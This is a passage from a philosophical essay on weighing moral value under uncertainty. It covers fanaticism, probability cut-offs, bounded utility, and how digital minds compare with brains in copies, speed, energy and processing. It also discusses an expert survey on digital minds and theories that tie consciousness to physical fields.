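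However, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that rejecting fanaticism also has problems. Suppose someone is sure of saving one life and can exchange this for a 99% chance of saving a thousand. That looks like a good trade. She can then keep giving up a hundredth of her remaining chance to save a thousand times as many lives. After 2,300 such trades, she has less than a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ lives. If each trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements is itself an improvement, the final gamble is better than saving one life for certain. To avoid this conclusion, she must reject the second assumption or refuse one of the trades, although each reduces her chance by only a hundredth and multiplies the number of lives she could save by a thousand.

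Wilkinson also describes a person who rejects fanaticism and doesn't know how much value there was in a distant civilisation that her choice can't affect. In some cases, she must choose the safe option even though she knows she would prefer the risky one whatever she learned about that civilisation. The foundation could be in a similar position with remote hydrogen, whose value it doesn't know and can't change.

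The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2023) that the general principle behind this objection also conflicts with fanaticism. Consider a lottery ticket that pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on without limit. Its expected value is infinite. Once a fanatic learns what her ticket has won, she has only a finite sum, so she would pay a fee to exchange it for a fresh ticket. Since she would do so whatever she learned, the principle implies that, before she learns anything, she should prefer paying the fee for a fresh ticket to keeping her own, even though both tickets offer the same chances of the same prizes. The principle can still support fanaticism if it covers only gambles with a finite number of outcomes, but its defenders then have to explain why it should be limited in this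 way.

### Small enough to ignore

One way to reject fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero, and Sandberg and Manheim argue for such a cut-off. In their example, Robert gives up a certain $1 for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. If he won, he might see the money in his account, read about it in newspapers and hear about it from everyone he knew. Even if all this evidence were 10⁵⁰ times more likely if he had won than if he had lost, the odds against his having won would still be about 10⁵⁰ to one. They find it absurd for him to give up a certain gain for something he could never believe had happened.

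They suggest that a probability is meaningless for decisions if no possible evidence could overcome it. As a generous limit on the strength of evidence, they use the number of quantum states of the visible universe, about e^(10¹²³). This limit would exclude Tomasik's chance of 10^(−10^(10⁵⁵)) that virtual particles are conscious. But it would allow a chance of one in 10^(10¹⁰⁰), and multiplying that by T still gives practically T.

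The argument also fits the foundation's problem poorly. There is evidence of Robert's bank balance, but nobody knows what would count as evidence that an atom suffers. If a person gives panpsychism a probability of 1%, there may be no feasible observation that would convince her of it, yet 1% is not too small to guide a choice.

A stricter cut-off would exclude more wagers, but its effect depends on how the possibilities are divided. Suppose the foundation ignores any probability below one in a million and gives a 1% chance to atoms having some weight. If it divides that 1% equally among 100,000 hypotheses about the exact weight, each has a probability of one in ten million, so the foundation ignores them all and loses the whole 1%. The same problem arises with actions. If a million people each take an independent one-in-ten-million risk of causing a disaster, the cut-off lets each of them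 ignore the risk, but together they have almost a 10% chance of causing at least one.

A cut-off that excludes small probabilities also doesn't exclude small moral weights. If someone is certain that a year of vacuum counts for 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of a year of human life, she gives that view a probability of 1, so the cut-off doesn't exclude it. On her view, the vacuum outweighs every mind if it lasts for T years, and the only small probability is the chance of changing the vacuum.

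### A limit on value

The foundation could instead keep every probability but cap the value of any outcome. If utility levels off towards a ceiling, T years of physics can add at most the distance to that ceiling, and a one-in-a-billion chance of that gain can add at most a billionth of that distance to expected utility.

A ceiling on utility limits the wager only to the extent that the ceiling is low. Suppose the utility of v improved hours is v/(v + c), which rises from 0 towards 1 and reaches one half when v equals c. If c is 10⁴⁰, a thousand improved hours have a utility of about 10⁻³⁷, while a one-in-a-billion chance of almost reaching the ceiling has an expected utility of about 10⁻⁹, so the foundation would still bet on physics. If c is 1,000, the thousand hours have a utility of one half, and the foundation would help the simulated people.

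But a low ceiling makes the choice depend on value that the foundation cannot affect. Suppose c is 1,000 and the foundation is choosing between improving 1,000 hours for certain and a 10% chance of improving a million hours.

| Improved hours that already exist elsewhere | Gain in utility from 1,000 hours for certain | Expected gain from a 10% chance of a million hours | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
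| None | 0.5 | 0.1 | The certain hours |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00005 | The gamble |

To decide whom to help today, the foundation would have to know how well things went in ancient Egypt or on distant planets. If atoms have moral weight, it would also have to include the value of all the matter it can't change. Under one exponential formula, known amounts of value elsewhere don't affect the decision, but the formula limits only how good things can be, not how bad. Tomasik is mainly concerned with suffering, so the formula would not weaken a wager about preventing it.

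### Finite but still lopsided

Sandberg and Manheim argue that if present physics is roughly right, our decisions can create only a finite amount of value, even if utility has no upper limit. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, we can never reach anything now more than about 14.5 billion light years away. The matter within that distance is finite and can store only a finite amount of information, and structures complex enough to value anything will eventually break down.

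This removes some paradoxes about infinity, but one finite amount can still be far larger than another. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the mass of the Milky Way would make about 4 × 10⁴⁰ human bodies of 70 kilograms each, ignoring the need for air, food and gravity. Those bodies would contain roughly 3 × 10⁶⁸ atoms. If each atom counted for 10⁻²⁰ as much as a person, the atoms together would count for tens of millions of times as much as the people. At 10⁻⁴⁰, they would count for almost nothing by comparison. Knowing that both totals are finite does not help the foundation choose between these weights.

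They argue that in a finite universe, a finite exchange rate can represent an absolute priority. Thinking that one banana is better than any number of blueberries may seem to require giving the banana infinite value. But a galaxy made entirely of blueberries would hold only a few times 10⁴⁵ of them, so a banana worth slightly more than that many blueberries would outweigh them all.

Sandberg and Manheim also concede that their argument could be mistaken. If there is any chance that physics allows infinite value after all, the expected value is infinite, and the wager applies again in a stronger form than Tomasik's.

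## How are digital minds weighed against brains?

Most writers who compare value across substrates focus on computers and brains rather than atoms. The foundation needs that comparison too, because it has been measuring its options in improved hours for simulated people without settling how much such an hour is worth relative to an hour for someone with a living brain. A computer can differ from a brain in size, speed and energy use, and it can run many copies of one program. How these differences affect total value depends on whether value belongs to programs, to matter, or to some physical feature that brains have and computers lack.

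### Copies and circuits

Suppose the foundation's 1,000 simulated people are 1,000 runs of one program with identical inputs, and so identical thoughts. On Bostrom's view, each run has its own experience, so the foundation would improve 1,000 hours of experience. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff holds instead that brains in the same state share a single experience. Bostrom objects that a brain could then start to feel something at 10:32 p.m., when it enters a state no brain has been in before, and stop two minutes later, when it enters a state that has already occurred. If the universe is infinite, every possible brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already, so on Zuboff's view nobody could cause any pain.

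These consequences are hard to accept, which is a good reason to count copies separately. But copies might still not count in full. Someone who values variety could think that 1,000 identical hours contain less good than 1,000 different ones, even if each hour is experienced separately.

More hardware does not always mean more copies of a mind. In Bostrom's example of a computer whose wires are split in two, the second experience begins when insulation separates the halves, because only then could each half respond separately to different inputs. He contrasts this with a machine in which every logic gate has a duplicate, but the outputs of each pair rejoin before the next pair. This machine has twice as many components but still runs one mind. Someone who values the program would see no gain in the extra gates, while someone who values the matter would say that the machine contains roughly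 twice as much of what has value.

Tomasik's essay at Reducing Suffering on which computations matter starts by asking whether a person could tell "from the inside" which of two brains she has. She could not feel how thick her wires are, so by this test thicker wires make no difference to her. She also could not tell which of two identical copies she was, but this shows only that the copies are worth the same, and two together could still be worth more than one.

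Even a program-level count can depend on the hardware. Bostrom imagines a computer whose gates each follow their rules with 99% probability. A complex program would usually go wrong on it, but on a lucky run every gate might respond correctly. Such a run would contain one full experience if the gates were perfectly reliable, and none if they responded at random, because it would then only imitate the program. Bostrom thinks the quantity of experience changes smoothly between these extremes, so a machine could have, say, 0.85 of an experience. If the experience were a pain, it would feel the same to the person, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

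If unreliability reduces the quantity of experience, the effect hardly matters for ordinary computers, whose gates almost never fail. It could matter for brains, because neurons are much less reliable than transistors. A silicon copy of a brain might then contain more experience than the brain itself, unless the noise in neurons is part of what the brain computes.

### Speed and energy

The clocks in computer processors tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. At 1,000 times human speed, a digital mind would do about 42 days of human thinking in one hour of clock time. They measure the benefit of a longer life in subjective time, the time the mind lives through, but the Global Priorities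 Institute treats the choice between subjective and clock time as an open question.

The choice of measure affects what the foundation should buy. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice the hardware budget, up to speeds well above human. So for about the same money, the foundation could run one person at 1,000 times normal speed or 1,000 people at normal speed. Both options provide 1,000 hours of subjective time for every hour on the clock. In clock time, the fast person gets one hour and the others get 1,000 between them. Measured by matter, the options are about equal, since both use a similar amount of hardware for an hour.

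Suppose an operator slows a simulation so much that an hour-long headache takes a year to run. The simulated person notices no change, because her thoughts slow down with the pain, but measuring the headache by clock time would make it 8,760 times as bad. Subjective time is a more plausible measure for anyone who values what a mind experiences, though someone who thinks value belongs to matter over a period of time has less reason to accept it.

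Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy needed to keep one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for one month of human life. If each digital mind counts as much as a person, running the digital minds does 120 times as much good as keeping the person alive. If welfare is proportional to energy use, both uses of the energy do the same amount of good.

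Energy is better treated as a resource that minds need than as a measure of their welfare. As with the computer that runs in the cold, greater efficiency reduces the energy each thought uses without changing the thoughts, and it would be strange if this made the people in the computer matter less. Someone who holds a matter-level view can accept that result, but they would then have to give moral weight to an electric kettle, which also uses energy.

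### More welfare from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could gain far more welfare from the same resources than people do. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being, and they describe nine ways digital minds might become one.

Some of these ways require only that a digital mind can matter about as much as a person. Given spare hardware, a computer could copy an adult mind almost at once, whereas a human pregnancy takes nine months and produces a baby. Digital minds would also need no food or medical care, and virtual housing costs less than real housing. If simulated people have the same experiences as other people, being easy to copy and inexpensive to support is enough to make their total welfare very large.

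Other ways require each digital mind to have better experiences than any person can. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary argument that such experiences are possible. An animal in a fire can, within moments, lose all its future chances to reproduce, but no single meal or mating offers a comparable gain per second. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers would not face this constraint and might design minds whose pleasures were as intense as the worst pains.

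The evolutionary argument makes it plausible that digital minds could feel stronger pleasures than humans do, but it doesn't provide a scale for measuring pleasure beyond human experience. Preferences are even harder to compare, because comparing their strength across agents requires a further rule. Shulman and Bostrom note that a rule that gives every agent an equal say might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. The case for super-beneficiaries is therefore much stronger when it rests on the number of minds than on how intensely each one feels or wants things.

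Shulman and Bostrom also ask how welfare changes with the size of a mind. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to run the mind, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the most welfare, whereas a few giant minds do if it grows faster. They think it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient, although a theory that defines well-being by reference to human nature might have that result.

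### One large mind or many small ones

One simple rule gives a system a moral weight of nᵃ, where n is its processing as a multiple of a human brain's, so a human has a weight of 1. The exponent a sets how quickly weight grows with processing. If a is 0, the amount of processing makes no difference. If a is 1, doubling the processing doubles the weight, and if a is 2, it quadruples the weight.

Take a computer with 1,000 times the processing of a human brain. It could run one very large mind, 1,000 minds the size of a human's, or a million minds a thousandth of that size. The totals, in humans, are:

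| Exponent | One mind, 1,000 times human size | 1,000 human-sized minds | A million minds, a thousandth of human size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | About 32 | 1,000 | About 32,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The amount of processing is the same throughout, but the best use of the computer depends entirely on the exponent. The number of minds the computer is running also becomes important. A million conversations running on one AI model could be one mind or a million. The total is the same either way at an exponent of 1, but it can differ enormously at any of the other exponents.

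The same rule can be applied to energy use instead of processing. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, each digital mind uses a 120th as much energy as a person. The energy a person uses in a month supports digital minds with a combined weight of 120 people at an exponent of 0, about 11 at 0.5, one at 1 and a 120th of a person at 2.

Someone unsure of the exponent faces the two-envelopes problem again. If the four exponents in the table are equally likely and a human is the unit, the large mind has an expected weight of about 250,000 humans. If the large mind is the unit, a human has an expected weight of about 0.26, so the large mind counts for only about four humans. The first figure is preferable if a human's value stays fixed while the exponent varies.

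The calculation also needs an exchange rate between a machine's operations and a brain's activity. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports one surveyed expert's assumption that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations on numbers) each second. That is about 12,000 operations a second for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. If the true figure were 100 times higher, the computer in the table would have only ten times the processing of a brain. With an exponent of 2, the large mind's weight would then fall from a million humans to 100.

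Even a correct conversion would not make operations a good measure of welfare. Suppose programmers find a way to run the same simulated person with a third of the operations. Her weight would fall to a third at an exponent of 1 and to a ninth at an exponent of 2, although nothing in her life had changed. Such a gain is plausible, since the survey report also includes an estimate that AI algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. Someone who values the program would want to count the mental functions it carries out, but there is no agreed way to count them.

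Much of a brain's processing may have little to do with welfare. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a large part of the human cortex handles detailed vision, yet blind people appear to be just as aware as sighted ones. *Prioritizing AI welfare means prioritizing consciousness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an AI that does ten times as much computation as a human cortex. Its welfare might be worth that of ten humans, a tenth of a human or nothing, because people do not experience everything their brains compute, and we don't know what, if anything, the AI would experience.

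The number of operations a computer performs is also a poor measure of its physical activity. In *Costs of Embodiment*, Gómez Emilsson considers a flat computer in which every component has a direct link to every other. Six components need 15 links, which cross at 15 points. Twenty components need 190 links, which cross at 4,845 points, and signals that meet at these crossings delay one another. Counting operations leaves out the links and the delays, so even someone who values only physical processes would have to look at the machine itself.

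### What the experts forecast

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about digital minds, which they defined as any computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 academics in philosophy, cognitive science and other fields, seven professional forecasters, and four people who reported no specific expertise. The median estimates were 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, 20% that one would exist by 2030, and 50% that one would exist by 2050.

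For the question most relevant to the exchange rate, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then estimated how long it would take for the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds to match that of various numbers of humans.

| Humans matched | Median estimate (years after the first digital mind) | Mean estimate, leaving out "never" (years) |
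|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million | 2 | 33.2 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 497.6 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few respondents expected very slow growth. Most respondents doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times human welfare capacity would contribute much within the first ten years. The short median times therefore seem to reflect how quickly respondents expect digital minds to multiply more than how much they expect each one to feel.

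These forecasts do not supply an exchange rate, because a trillion humans' worth of capacity could mean a trillion minds that each count as one human, or a billion that each count as 1,000. Caviola and Saad also told respondents to ignore digital minds with much less welfare capacity than a human, partly to avoid disagreements about huge populations of them. The exchange rate matters most for these populations. One respondent expected such minds to match humanity's total welfare capacity within a year or two of their creation.

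Caviola and Saad let respondents decide what counts as one mind because they could not find a suitable rule. They thought most answers would not depend much on this choice. That is reasonable for predictions of when digital minds will arrive, but less so for estimates of total welfare capacity, as the table of exponents shows. They also warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who already consider digital minds likely or important.

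More recent work has focused on how many digital minds there may be. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, makes two kinds of forecast for the coming decades, one based on how widely people will adopt AI systems for particular uses and the other on the production and efficiency of computer chips. He counts systems with observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence, which make them natural candidates for moral concern, so he doesn't first have to settle which systems are conscious. To estimate total welfare, one would still need to multiply the count by the probability that the candidates have welfare and by their weight if they do.

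### If experience needs the right physics

All these estimates would be far too high if computers cannot have experiences. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note that some theories of consciousness rule out digital minds, others allow them, and many do not address the question. Proposed requirements for consciousness include being alive, having an evolutionary history, and having electrical properties that brains have and conventional computers lack. The three disagree about how plausible the theories are, but all think the matter is too uncertain to set digital minds aside.

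Gómez Emilsson argues that complex, unified experience is at best very difficult to produce in a digital computer and may be impossible. He starts from the fact that a moment of experience contains many things at once. Someone who sees a blue patch beside a yellow one sees both in a single visual field. Something must join these pieces of information and separate them from everything outside the experience.

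He thinks the boundary must be sharp. If one sensation belongs to the same experience as a second, and the second to the same experience as a third, then the first and third also belong together. He argues that this would no longer hold if sensations could partly belong to an experience. The boundary must also affect what the system does, since people can talk about their experiences, and it must not depend on how an observer interprets the system.

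On Gómez Emilsson's account, a digital computer fails these tests. No sharp physical edge separates one pulse of current from the next, and what the machine computes depends on an interpretation, as in the dispute about rocks and programs. Engineers also design chips so that the machine's overall state does not disturb individual gates, which leaves a unified experience no way to affect the computation. He suggests that experiences are closed-off pockets in the brain's electromagnetic field, and that their shape has physical effects and looks the same to every observer.

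One can question his claim about sharp boundaries. A person might be aware of a first sound together with a second, and of the second together with a third, without being aware of the first and third together. In that case boundaries could be blurred. Physicists and neuroscientists could look for electromagnetic pockets in brains, but finding them would not show that experience consists of them. Computers also have electromagnetic fields, and if pockets formed there, their shapes would presumably depend on the chip's wiring and currents. The same program might then produce different experiences on differently designed chips.

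The thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips is a natural reply to Gómez Emilsson. If a person's experience faded as the chips went in, it seems she should notice, yet she would go on saying that everything looked normal. Gómez Emilsson answers that the experiment assumes a brain divides into parts that chips can replace. If experience needs a physical whole, replacing the parts could destroy her experience without changing her behaviour. Bostrom, who doesn't reject digital minds, points out that her experience could also shrink in quantity while its quality stayed the same, so she would have no change to notice.

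If Gómez Emilsson is right, the foundation's simulated people have zero weight as minds, however many there are and however fast they run. The matter in their computer could still have whatever weight matter has elsewhere. His view also allows for artificial minds in machines with the right kind of field.

If the foundation is only 90% sure of his view, and otherwise counts simulated people in full, the 1,000 improved hours have an expected value of 100 hours in human units. This lowers the break-even weight of a collision from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²⁸ of an hour of human experience, a tenfold change that is small compared with the uncertainty about atoms.

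### Nearly all the value, at 1% credence

Some people conclude that digital minds hold nearly all of the expected value in the future, even if they are probably not conscious. They multiply a small probability of consciousness by a very large number. Their argument does not rely on a probability so small that one might treat it as zero, so it is less open to the charge of fanaticism than the wager about empty space.

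The survey's ten-year forecast is too small to support the conclusion at low credence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that digital minds have any welfare, and expects their welfare capacity to match that of a trillion humans if they do. Their expected welfare capacity is then that of 10 billion humans, about the same as humanity's. For digital minds to dominate at 1%, their population would have to grow much larger, perhaps by using energy and materials from space.

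An uncertain exchange rate does not by itself defeat the argument. Suppose a future civilisation runs 10²⁰ digital minds alongside 10¹⁰ people. If there is a 1% chance that each digital mind counts as much as a person and a 99% chance that it counts for nothing, their expected moral weight equals that of 10¹⁸ people, a hundred million times humanity's. Even if each counted for only a millionth of a person in the 1% case, they would still outweigh humanity a hundred to one in expectation.

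But the calculation assumes that a person matters equally whether or not digital minds are conscious. To cancel the result, a human life would have to matter about a hundred million times as much if digital minds feel nothing as it would if they are conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness is a real property, and is unsure only whether computers have it, has little reason to believe this. Using a human as the unit of comparison is also easier to defend for digital minds than for atoms, because a simulated person would share a human's memories, desires and ways of thinking.

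Someone unsure whether to value the program or the living body has less reason to accept the calculation. If the two views have no common unit, multiplying by 10²⁰ does not show that more is at stake on the view that values the program. A moral parliament would give a view with a 1% probability only 1% of the influence.

The claim that digital minds hold "nearly all" the value also leaves out physical processes. At the same 1% credence, the hydrogen in the observable universe had an expected value of 10¹⁸ humans, the same as the 10²⁰ digital minds. Both totals come from invented inputs, and a slightly larger population or a slightly higher moral weight per atom would break the tie. Anyone who uses this arithmetic to put digital minds ahead of people needs a separate reason not to put atoms ahead of people too. One reason is that nobody knows how to help an atom, whereas people will design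 digital minds and decide how to treat them.

Even if the total is large, more digital minds would not necessarily be better. When Caviola and Saad asked whether digital minds' combined welfare would be positive or negative ten years after the first one appeared, the answers leaned slightly positive, but a fifth of respondents expected it to be negative. Hopeful respondents said developers might design digital minds to be happy, while others feared suffering during training or neglect by people who did not believe the minds were conscious.

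Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They do not conclude that people should hand everything over. For someone who adds up welfare and counts digital minds in full, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, the split may be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth that even 0.01% of it would be enormous.

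This compromise needs no exchange rate between a digital mind and a person, since each side judges it on its own scale. It works because extra wealth eventually adds little to ordinary human interests. But it offers little to someone who values total welfare without limit and thinks computers feel nothing. If she could use the resources to support ever more living people, the split would give her only about a ten-thousandth of what she wanted.
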